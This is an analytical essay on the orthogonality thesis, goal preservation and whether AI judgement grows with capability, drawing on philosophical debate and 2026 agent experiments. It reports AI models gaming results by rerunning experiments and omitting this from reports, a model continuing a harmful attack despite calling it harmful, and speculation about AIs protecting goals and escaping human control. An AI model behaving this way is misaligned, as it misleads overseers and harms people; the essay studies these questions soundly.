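Müller and Cannon begin their case against combining instrumental intelligence with existential risk with chess programs. An ordinary chess program can't threaten anybody, however well it plays, because it knows nothing beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it would win more games with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and perhaps no humans. Müller and Cannon reply that this machine is now considering the world beyond the game. An adult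 playing chess with a small child can do that too, remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can look beyond the game when it needs electricity would never consider whether winning is worth such measures.

One argument against combining general intelligence with orthogonality is based on human experience. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could reconsider and reject that goal, so a far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

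Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI suppose that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, but not that it could think winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon call the line between these two kinds of thought arbitrary.

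The distinction looks less arbitrary if we ask whether each thought helps the program to win. Thoughts of robbing the bank and staying switched on do, while the thought that some things matter more than Go doesn't. Müller and Cannon's contrast between a foot soldier and a general has the same weakness. The soldier solves the problem in front of him, while the general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general is still trying to win the war, so she has changed only an instrumental goal. Müller and Cannon need an example of a general who asks whether the war is worth winning.

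They expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they accept that there may be a sound argument for existential risk.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021) answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A machine that is good enough at reaching its goals in the real world can get out of human control, whatever else it can or can't do. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways a defender might explain why a superintelligence wouldn't give up a bad goal, and Häggström considers each.

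Häggström rejects the possible defense that the AI is unable to reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence by definition far exceeds humans in nearly every field of thought, including ethics.

Häggström thinks an AI would reflect on its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing good ones is a large part of intelligence. He is less sure that an AI able to reflect on its final goals would do so. People seem to take stock of their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. But he calls this a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on the AI's design.

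Häggström rules out another possibility, that the AI would reflect, adopt a better goal and then fail to act on it. He argues that in AI theory an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards, so if it carries on turning people into paperclips, it hasn't adopted a better goal.

He answers that the AI could reflect on its final goal but would hardly ever revise it. Suppose the paperclip maker considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Since it hasn't switched yet, it can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a trillion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal. Bostrom gives the same reason for expecting intelligent agents to protect their final goals, and calls this tendency goal-content integrity.

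Häggström allows exceptions. In his example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. It threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the same goal. In return, it promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips. Bostrom mentions gentler cases, such as an agent that comes to value keeping its promises because others can inspect its goals and won't otherwise trade with it.

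Müller and Cannon argue that a paperclip-making machine that knows only about bending wire could never act beyond the factory, while one that can outwit everybody must also be able to consider its goal in a wider context, where paperclips look unimportant. Häggström argues that the second machine would consider that context whenever doing so helped it make paperclips. For example, it could write an excellent essay on why people matter more than paperclips to get more wire.

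The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what is in dispute. The reply also means that no apparent change of goal could count as evidence against him.

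He treats human changes of heart in a similar way. People revise their goals, he suggests, because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. Someone who gives up paperclips on leaving home may only ever have wanted to please their parents. This explains some cases fairly well, but anyone can invent a hidden goal to explain any change of heart. It is safer to conclude that humans, the only general intelligences we know well, don't seem to have a single fixed goal. That doesn't show that an AI couldn't have one, but it is a reason not to assume that it would.

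### From thinking about ethics to changing a goal

Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could think about ethics. They disagree about whether doing so would give it a reason or a motive to change its goal. Häggström points out that being able to think about a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. A superintelligent Go program may correctly conclude that "killing everyone would be bad" is false if "bad" means only "reduces the number of Go wins".

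A moral realist will object that "bad" doesn't mean "bad for winning at Go". Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks or wants. Häggström accepts that this could defeat his reasoning, but says that realism isn't enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. Philosophers call the claim that moral knowledge motivates by itself internalism. Häggström calls the whole package the Moral Realism Tall Order. If we assume that the true morality forbids turning people into paperclips, the possibilities are roughly these:

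| Are there objective moral truths? | Can any highly intelligent agent discover them? | Do they motivate an agent that knows them? | What the paperclip maker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Keeps its goal |
| Yes | No | – | May keep its goal out of ignorance |
| Yes | Yes | No | Knows that its goal is wrong and may keep it |
| Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Keeps its goal if its desire for paperclips is stronger |
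| Yes | Yes | Decisively | Gives up its goal |

David Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, moral knowledge alone can't change the paperclip maker's behaviour. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, though. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. Or grasping moral facts might take a special faculty, which an agent could lack and still be brilliant at everything that matters for planning.

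Müller and Cannon discuss two of these escapes and think defenders would need to argue for them. Someone who says that no goal is better than any other can keep the orthogonality thesis. But Müller and Cannon think this person can then call human extinction a risk only by the standards of one ethical outlook among many, and cannot even discuss which outlook is better. Häggström, who is sceptical of moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. His objection seems right, since people can care a great deal about human survival, and give each other reasons to, without being moral realists.

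An AI that satisfied the whole Tall Order wouldn't necessarily be safe, because even with perfect judgement about ends it might do things that almost everyone would consider a catastrophe. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires as much pleasure as possible. An AI that followed it would have strong reasons to rebuild all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon, too, think there is something to be said for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

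Häggström deals with this uncertainty by giving the Tall Order a probability between zero and one. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If they think it has a 30% chance of being true, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. The moral argument therefore reduces the worry somewhat, but would remove it only for someone who was certain of the argument.

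The behavior of AI models in 2026 is modest evidence about motivation. Mythos 5 answered that its attack would harm a real person and then continued the attack, which shows that a system can give correct moral answers without acting on them. This doesn't show what a superintelligence would do, and a believer in the Tall Order could say that the model never really understood what it was saying.

### Finding moral truths like other truths

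Some moral realists think the Tall Order is likely to be true, at least for a machine able to take over the world. Such a machine would have to reason well about almost everything, including facts that nobody can see or touch, such as those of calculus or the fact that a bachelor can't be married. If moral truths are also abstract facts, we should expect the machine to discover them too. It would learn that happiness is worth pursuing and that paperclips aren't, and because it is rational, it would change its goal.

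On this view, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker proves little. We can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, but we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to reject evolution, because its general ability to weigh evidence would lead it to the right answer. Human history also offers some support. Evolution shaped people to survive and have children, yet some have come, through reflection, to care about strangers and question their own instincts.

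One common reply is that moral mistakes differ from mathematical ones. Valuing only paperclips doesn't seem to involve a contradiction, as believing in married bachelors does. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of beliefs and values, but there may be very many sets that contain none. If so, the beliefs and values an agent ends up with depend on those it starts with, and a paperclip maker could reason its way to a consistent devotion to paperclips. Supporters of the argument answer that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths. We do seem to grasp some truths this way, but the dispute is over whether moral truths are among them.

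Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays raises another difficulty. The man knows that the pain will be just as bad and that the calendar is only a convention, so more information would not help him. If his attitude is irrational, he lacks something other than knowledge or planning skill. Assuming that every superintelligence must have this extra thing means assuming that the orthogonality thesis is false, which the argument was meant to prove.

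A reader of *General purpose intelligence* suggested how intelligence might shape an AI's goals. An AI might be unable to improve itself beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can state precisely. That ability might also lead it to dislike arbitrary goals and settle on a less arbitrary one, such as pleasure. Every AI above that point would then share a goal. Armstrong answered that he had meant to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible, and asked why the same ability should produce the same goal in every agent. Another reader observed that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent reach whatever goal it has, but a paperclip maker doesn't get more paperclips by avoiding arbitrary goals. This objection weakens the proposal considerably, except for agents that never had a definite goal to protect, which may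 include people and some AI systems.

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis suggests that a path could end almost anywhere, and the Tall Order suggests that every path ends at the same place. There could also be a few dozen endpoints, or none. If there were a few dozen, designers couldn't freely choose an AI's goal, but they could try to start it near a good one.

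### Goals that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor, another critic of the orthogonality thesis, defends a position between these extremes, which she calls obliqueness. She doubts that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. Suppose the household assistant has the goal "keep milk in the fridge". It then learns about oat drink, powdered milk and a laboratory process that makes milk without a cow. It now has to decide which of these count as "milk", and its original goal doesn't specify which. A paperclip maker that revised its whole picture of physics would face the same problem with "paperclip". So some of what an agent wants has to change as it learns, though not necessarily towards human morality.

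Taylor also thinks that ways of building minds favour some goals over others. Her example is an AI that learns to play Minecraft by trial and error. If its designers reward it only for finishing the game, in practice it fails to learn. If they instead reward it for exploring and collecting materials, it is much more likely to finish, even though it isn't rewarded for finishing. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, she concludes that orthogonality holds for almost no architectures (the basic designs of AI systems). She accepts that some design might be neutral between goals, so her argument doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle.

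Her objection is more effective against the stronger thesis that giving a superintelligence a bizarre goal involves no special difficulty. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues similarly that a design able to serve any goal is possible but inefficient. An agent with a particular purpose can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it, while a fully neutral agent has to learn everything in case it matters. Real systems will probably fall between the two.

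*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes the more modest claim that any agent with a goal must rank the steps towards it, and that this ranking is a simple kind of moral reasoning. For instance, a paperclip maker might have to decide whether to risk all future production on a gamble that could multiply its output. But "moral" seems the wrong word for a calculation that leaves out everyone else's interests, and the essay concedes that an agent may never examine its final goal.

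The essay is more convincing about agents with many goals. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals because two of them conflict. An assistant that wants milk, friendly neighbours and a good night's sleep for everyone has to weigh these against each other before it touches the fire alarm. An agent with a single goal never has that reason to reflect. The essay speculates that thousands of goals might slow a superintelligence down enough to make it safer, since finding the best compromise among 1,000 goals could take 2^1000 operations, far more than any computer could perform. But this is a weak safeguard because an agent can act on a rough compromise, as people do every day.

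### The timing problem

Häggström's explanation of why the paperclip maker keeps its goal depends on the claim that an agent with a goal has reason to keep it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality from ends-rationality, which are roughly rationality about how to achieve one's goals and rationality about which goals to have.

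Suppose the paperclip maker does what it can to make paperclips until noon, then drops that goal and stops making them. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Judging whether it was right to give up the goal means judging its ends. People who expect superintelligent AIs to protect their goals usually appeal to means-rationality alone, which Southan and colleagues argue doesn't support this expectation.

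Critics reply that the AI decides before noon to drop the goal, while it still wants paperclips and can foresee that it will end up with far fewer of them. One critic, in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, called the dispute a debate over words. In this critic's view, the agents people fear want things the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone like that wouldn't willingly become a person who enjoys killing, whether or not doing so would be irrational.

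Another reader of the same paper described such agents with a formula. At time t₀ the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ V_t₀(s_t)

where s_t is the state of the world at a later time t, and V_t₀ is the value that the agent's *present* goals give to it. Compare this with an agent that values each future day by the goals it will have on that day, V_t(s_t). Suppose both now want paperclips and can make one a day for ten days. A pill would make them stop and take delight in pebbles instead, and the beach already offers two pebbles a day. The agent that looks ahead with its present goals scores the pill at 0 and refusing it at 10, so it refuses. The agent that uses its future goals scores the pill at 20, and takes it.

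Neither agent makes an arithmetic mistake or overlooks a means to its ends. So Southan and colleagues seem right that skill at choosing means doesn't by itself make an agent loyal to its goals. The critics are also right that somebody could build a loyal agent, perhaps without intending to. The reader who offered the formula thinks this likely, because people are roughly like that. So whether a superintelligent paperclip maker would stick to paperclips depends on its design. The timing problem doesn't help Müller and Cannon much, because being free to drop a foolish goal doesn't make an agent more likely to pick a sensible one.

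### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that we shouldn't expect realistic training, self-improvement and competition with other AIs to produce a brilliant AI with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips. It accepts that such an AI could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality.

The essay argues that a paperclip maker is at a disadvantage against a rival that simply values becoming more capable. The paperclip maker has to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every revision of its picture of the world, keep treating paperclips as the point of everything after learning that this goal was an accident of training, and resist improvements to itself that might disturb it. The rival has to do none of this, so over time it should win. If all advanced minds drift towards one goal, the essay concludes,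 that goal will be more intelligence. It gives humans as an early example, arguing that an urge to look into the next valley grew into a desire to map the early universe once it was joined to general intelligence.

Defenders of orthogonality have objected that the thesis was never about which minds would win a competition. Somebody could build a superintelligence with any goal even if some goals are more likely than others to emerge from training. This is a fair defence of Bostrom's thesis, but anyone who uses the paperclip story to predict what real AI systems will do needs a claim about likelihood, and that claim is open to the essay's criticism.

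Its opponents can also say that a paperclip maker would pursue intelligence anyway, as a means. It could spend a million years on science and self-improvement, and start making paperclips once it had no rivals left. The essay replies that selection also tests whether a goal survives all that reflection. Perhaps it does, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage it is to keep a foolish goal in reserve, and the disadvantage might be tiny. Competition also doesn't always favour intelligence. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves quickly could outcompete a few very clever ones.

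The essay concedes that its opponents make a strong point when they say that a system with a foolish goal might need to win only once. If it gained control early, it could prevent rivals from arising, which would end selection between agents. The essay answers that permanent control is itself a hard problem, since the winner would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own copies. These tasks would give the winner a lasting use for intelligence, but a paperclip maker could use its intelligence for them and still want paperclips.

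Even if the essay is right, the winning goal might not look like good judgement to anyone else. A machine that took the planet apart to build itself a larger brain would have avoided a goal as silly as making paperclips, but the essay concedes that it might not care whether people survived.

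## Whether judgement and wisdom come with capability

An AI with decent goals can still judge badly. A household assistant may try to get milk for its owners without disturbing the neighbours' sleep, and still misjudge whether two in the morning is too late to ring the grocer, or when to give up and go home. Almost all work involves decisions like these. If the ability to make them well grows with other abilities, very capable machines should also be sensible.

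### Judging well as a task

According to one argument, an unwise AI can't be fully general. Deciding whether to wake a grocer in the middle of the night counts as a task, because a person can do it well or badly. A fully general AI handles every kind of task. An AI that wakes grocers at that hour handles this kind badly, so it should be called less general rather than "general but unwise".

Poor judgement would be harder to work around than having no ear for music, because nobody can avoid using judgement. An accountant has to decide which odd figures to query, and a plumber has to decide whether a damp patch means a leak. A system that made such decisions badly would do many jobs badly, however much it knew about tax or pipes.

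An early version of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, requires an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly all fields, including "general wisdom", so an unwise intellect wouldn't qualify. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* requires only that an intellect greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and doesn't mention wisdom in the definition. Even if wisdom counts as a domain, "virtually all" allows exceptions. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* also complains that enthusiasts rarely explain how superhuman wisdom would solve problems such as poverty or global warming. The complaint is fair, because it is hard to say what a machine wiser than us would do differently.

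The usual reply to the argument is that generality comes in degrees. An unwise machine may not be fully general, but nothing else is either. We still call people generally intelligent when they are very bad with money. A machine that did every other kind of work superbly but had poor judgement might still be more general than any person, and it would be just as worrying if we didn't call it general.

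Judgement also often has no agreed test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran in 2014 and again in 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, each has accepted 12 or 13 that the other rejected, which is about half. An AI that disagreed with one committee this often might have poor judgement, or it might be as good a judge as the other committee.

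The lack of a test matters less in extreme cases. Reviewers who disagree about average papers can still agree about terrible ones, and hardly anyone would defend setting off the neighbours' fire alarm to get a pint of milk. So we can treat judgement as a task when a mistake is glaring, but the argument is weaker where sensible people disagree.

### Clever people who judge badly

The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for a failure to think rationally despite adequate intelligence. In his 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, he argues that intelligence tests measure how well people reason when told to, but not whether they notice that a situation calls for careful thought or look for evidence against their own opinions.

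In one experiment, Stanovich and Richard West told American participants about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. Nearly four in five thought the United States should ban it. Other participants were told that the car was American, a Ford Explorer, and only about half of them thought Germany should ban it. Stanovich calls this tendency to favour one's own side myside bias. Participants with high scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, showed about as much of it as those with low scores. In a 2007 study of more than 1,400 students, Stanovich and West again found that myside bias had almost no relation to cognitive ability.

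Other kinds of rational thinking are much more closely related to intelligence. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which covers skills such as reasoning about probability, avoiding overconfidence and giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Total scores on the test correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, so each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also be the more rational about three times in four.

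Critics can reasonably reply that we would expect a correlation close to 0.7 between two intelligence tests, so the new test may largely measure intelligence. The correlations for myside bias may be low partly because a few questions measure a person's bias only roughly, and because university students differ less in ability than the general population. It is also sometimes reasonable to judge new evidence by what one already believes. But none of this justifies the students' reasoning in the car experiment, where the cleverer ones did no better.

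In a 2010 study of something closer to wisdom, Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked Americans to read about conflicts between groups or individuals and predict what would happen. Raters scored the answers on whether people considered other points of view, expected circumstances to change, admitted the limits of their knowledge and looked for a compromise. Older people scored higher on average than younger ones, although they usually do worse on tests of quick reasoning. In 2013, the same group found that wise reasoning was only weakly related to intelligence, and that people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, while intelligence was not associated with satisfaction.

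A weak correlation is some evidence that people can be capable without being wise, but only if the raters measured wisdom. Looking for a compromise is unwise if one side is plainly right. People may also talk sensibly about strangers' conflicts and handle their own badly. In 2014, Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to think about a partner's infidelity and found that they reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship than about their own. The difference disappeared when people imagined their own problem from a distance, so wisdom seems to depend partly on the situation. Mythos 5 had a comparable gap between its answers about its attack and what it did.

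These studies can't show how closely judgement and capability will go together in machines, because people have similar brains and all grow up among others who object when they behave foolishly. A correlation that is 0.7 among people could be much higher or lower among AI systems, depending on how developers train them.

### What would make a machine wise

In their 2024 paper *Imagining and building wise machines*, Samuel Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues define wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that resist exact analysis, for example because they are ambiguous, new or too large to compute. Settling a family quarrel about an inheritance may require wisdom in this sense, while multiplying two numbers rarely does.

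Johnson and colleagues think that wise people use strategies at two levels. Some strategies apply directly to the problem, such as a rule of thumb or a story about how a similar situation turned out. Others are metacognitive, meaning they monitor and direct a person's own thinking. Their examples of these include intellectual humility (knowing what one doesn't know), deferring to people who know more, considering several possible futures, adapting to the context, seeking other perspectives and balancing conflicting interests.

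Johnson and colleagues emphasize metacognitive strategies, the ones that monitor thinking, most because rules of thumb often conflict. An assistant might have learned both "don't come home without the milk" and "don't disturb people at night", but neither rule settles what to do at two in the morning. The assistant has to notice the conflict, find out whatever would help resolve it (perhaps nobody needs the milk before noon) and check whether its plan makes sense before acting. They argue that AI research has mostly improved strategies for solving the problem itself and neglected metacognitive ones. They expect better monitoring to make AI more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand and safer. They also suggest that it may be easier to agree on good ways of thinking than on which values a machine should have.

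The account plausibly describes what the unwise assistant lacks. It is less informative about goals, because a careful burglar can also seek advice, consider several futures and know the limits of his knowledge. It also leaves testers with a problem, because a language model can easily write humble sentences that have no effect on what it does next.

### Research without an answer key

Scientific research needs this kind of monitoring because researchers often don't know whether an idea is failing or just needs a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues tested this monitoring in AI agents, which are models that work for long periods on their own. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the results. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data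 given to a certain kind of model no longer matches the expected data.

Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments, and internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

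The agents did well at engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, although nine of 11 colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

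The agents were much worse at deciding what to do with those ideas. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring, but settled on one approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents spent less than half of the money they had for running the model.

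The researchers gave each agent a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. It also raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as conclusions based on a few hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The other expert, David Africa, described the result as "dense and heavily hedged". Johnson and colleagues would count it as wise to use doubts to change course, but the agents didn't do this, even though their papers had plenty of the language of intellectual humility.

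Poor judgement may not explain the failures. Some of the study's researchers blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into an early belief. Forgetting may also have contributed, since both papers ran over the nine-page limit and the agents ignored rules about exploration that they had earlier acknowledged. The set-up also required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing couldn't report that and stop. This made writing up a failure a fairly natural choice, although the agents still had plenty of time to look for something better.

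Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent made the opposite mistake with its money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways, though it found real-world data where the first agent had mostly relied on artificial changes. The experiments covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the researchers, as they point out, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They have published the reviews and most of the records so others can check them.

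*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test, with a clearer standard of success. Epoch AI had models invent a technique for training AI, then compared each invention with a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper on the human technique. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips but had no internet access.

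Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous assessment. But it also slowed training. After adjusting for that and excluding gains from repeated runs, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique achieved no real improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its result may partly reflect that restriction.

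Both models made their results look better by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments. Scores vary by chance, so even if a new technique makes no difference, the best of five runs with it will beat a single run of the old one five times in six. The models' reasoning shows they knew that rerunning could raise scores this way. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention them.

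Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating or confusion, but ignorance of statistics doesn't explain it. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable cheating, and were surprised at how readily their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Perhaps the results differ because Epoch AI's task came with a score to raise.

Lack of skill explains part of the failure too. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned the human technique in training, but neither matched its results. Fable 5.1 started to implement it and stopped after several bad experiments. Abandoning a correct method too early is bad judgement, but better engineering might have prevented the bad experiments.

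### Ordinary office work

Most paid work is less open-ended than research, and Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. In its October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would reject or revise all of that work.

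The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small trial experiment on other models. It set such a low limit on how much they could write that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A sensible researcher would first suspect a flaw in the experiment. Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in the group's style, included so much information that it was hard to read, while a human designer kept the chart simple.

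Models improved quickly but unevenly. In the November round, Hong gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's general index of capability. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none. Two of Anthropic's models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models still tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also showed poor judgement by preferring their own work to better work by people.

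The 17-point gap suggests that a high general score doesn't determine how well a model does open-ended work. The gap doesn't measure judgement alone, because designing a chart also takes a good eye and drafting an article takes skill with words. But if judgement were simply a by-product of capability, it would be surprising for two equally capable models to differ this much.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a more favourable view of the same model. Mollick asked it to make the most impressive thing it could to show readers its abilities, gave it almost no further guidance, and found creativity and judgement in the resulting video. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he calls the model almost an AGI. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. One person's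 impression of a video is weaker evidence than a marked test, but choosing what will impress people requires judgement, and there is no obvious way to mark that choice automatically.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Judgement includes knowing how far to trust oneself, and this part can be measured. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain. The same test works for any system that states its confidence in each answer.

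Calibration alone isn't enough for good judgement. Suppose an assistant gets 70% of its answers right and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which answers to check. The assistant must also discriminate, by reporting higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Kirgis and colleagues report from other experiments that the leading models remain poor at discriminating in this way, even though their accuracy has risen. Their research agents had a related problem. The AI reviewer rated most of the papers a "weak reject", while the human experts rejected them outright. A "weak reject" suggests that a paper needs only a little more work, which gives the agent less reason to start again.

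Part of the cause may be how developers mark answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from 2025, that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with only a 10% chance of being right should still guess, because it gains 0.1 points on average and risks nothing. If wrong answers cost points, guessing stops being free. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, a model that has a probability p of being right can expect

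p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI published a striking comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

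When only right answers count, the older o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model. When each wrong answer also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 out of 100 and the newer model scores −4. The newer model gave about as many right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so judgement about when to answer can improve without any increase in knowledge. This counts against the idea that judgement simply follows from knowing more.

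### Training on results

The same problem could widen the gap between capability and judgement more generally. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This works best when a program can check the result. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but it can't easily check whether a researcher was right to abandon an idea. If most training goes into checkable tasks, models will improve faster at those than at judgement.

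Checkable tasks may also teach bad habits. Exercises almost always have a solution, so a model trained on millions of them has rarely needed to check whether a question makes sense. Kirgis and colleagues mention that in the summer of 2026 models still made mistakes on trick questions while doing extremely well on difficult programming tests. They see the same failure to question the premise in how their agents carried on with poor experiments.

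Training an AI on long tasks could help its judgement catch up with its other abilities, because people can often check the result of a task even when they can't check the decisions that led to it. Suppose a project involves ten separate decisions about what to doubt, what to try next and when to stop, and one bad decision ruins it. An AI that decides correctly 90% of the time will complete about 35% of such projects. If it improves to 99%, it will complete about 90%. Developers who reward finished projects are therefore also rewarding good judgement, without having to define it.

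Some evidence suggests that AI can manage long sequences of decisions when the result is clear. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent built an iPhone app and released it without help. In the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, cards that players choose early can decide fights much later. Mantell and Stewart report that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to win the game to winning over 90% of the time at the basic difficulty. But the models of mid-2026 still seemed to have difficulty learning from experience on the spot. In a test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, leading models could keep notes on what they learned from a complicated board game, but they did not improve in 30 attempts.

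Training on long projects is slow, though. A model can attempt a sum in seconds, but a single computer running six-day research projects one after another would finish only about 60 in a year. Each project involves hundreds of decisions but produces only one final result, so it is hard to work out which decisions helped. AI reviewers might make this easier by assessing the work at every stage. Kirgis and colleagues think this could lead to rapid progress if the reviewers can recognise good research, but their experiment can't show whether they can. The agent's own reviewer rejected every draft, and all the drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything regardless of quality would have looked just as accurate.

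Training an AI on a long task also teaches it only as much good sense as the task's result measures. An assistant rewarded for having milk in the fridge by breakfast may learn to plan its journey and avoid closed shops, but it may also learn to set off a fire alarm if that helps it get the milk.

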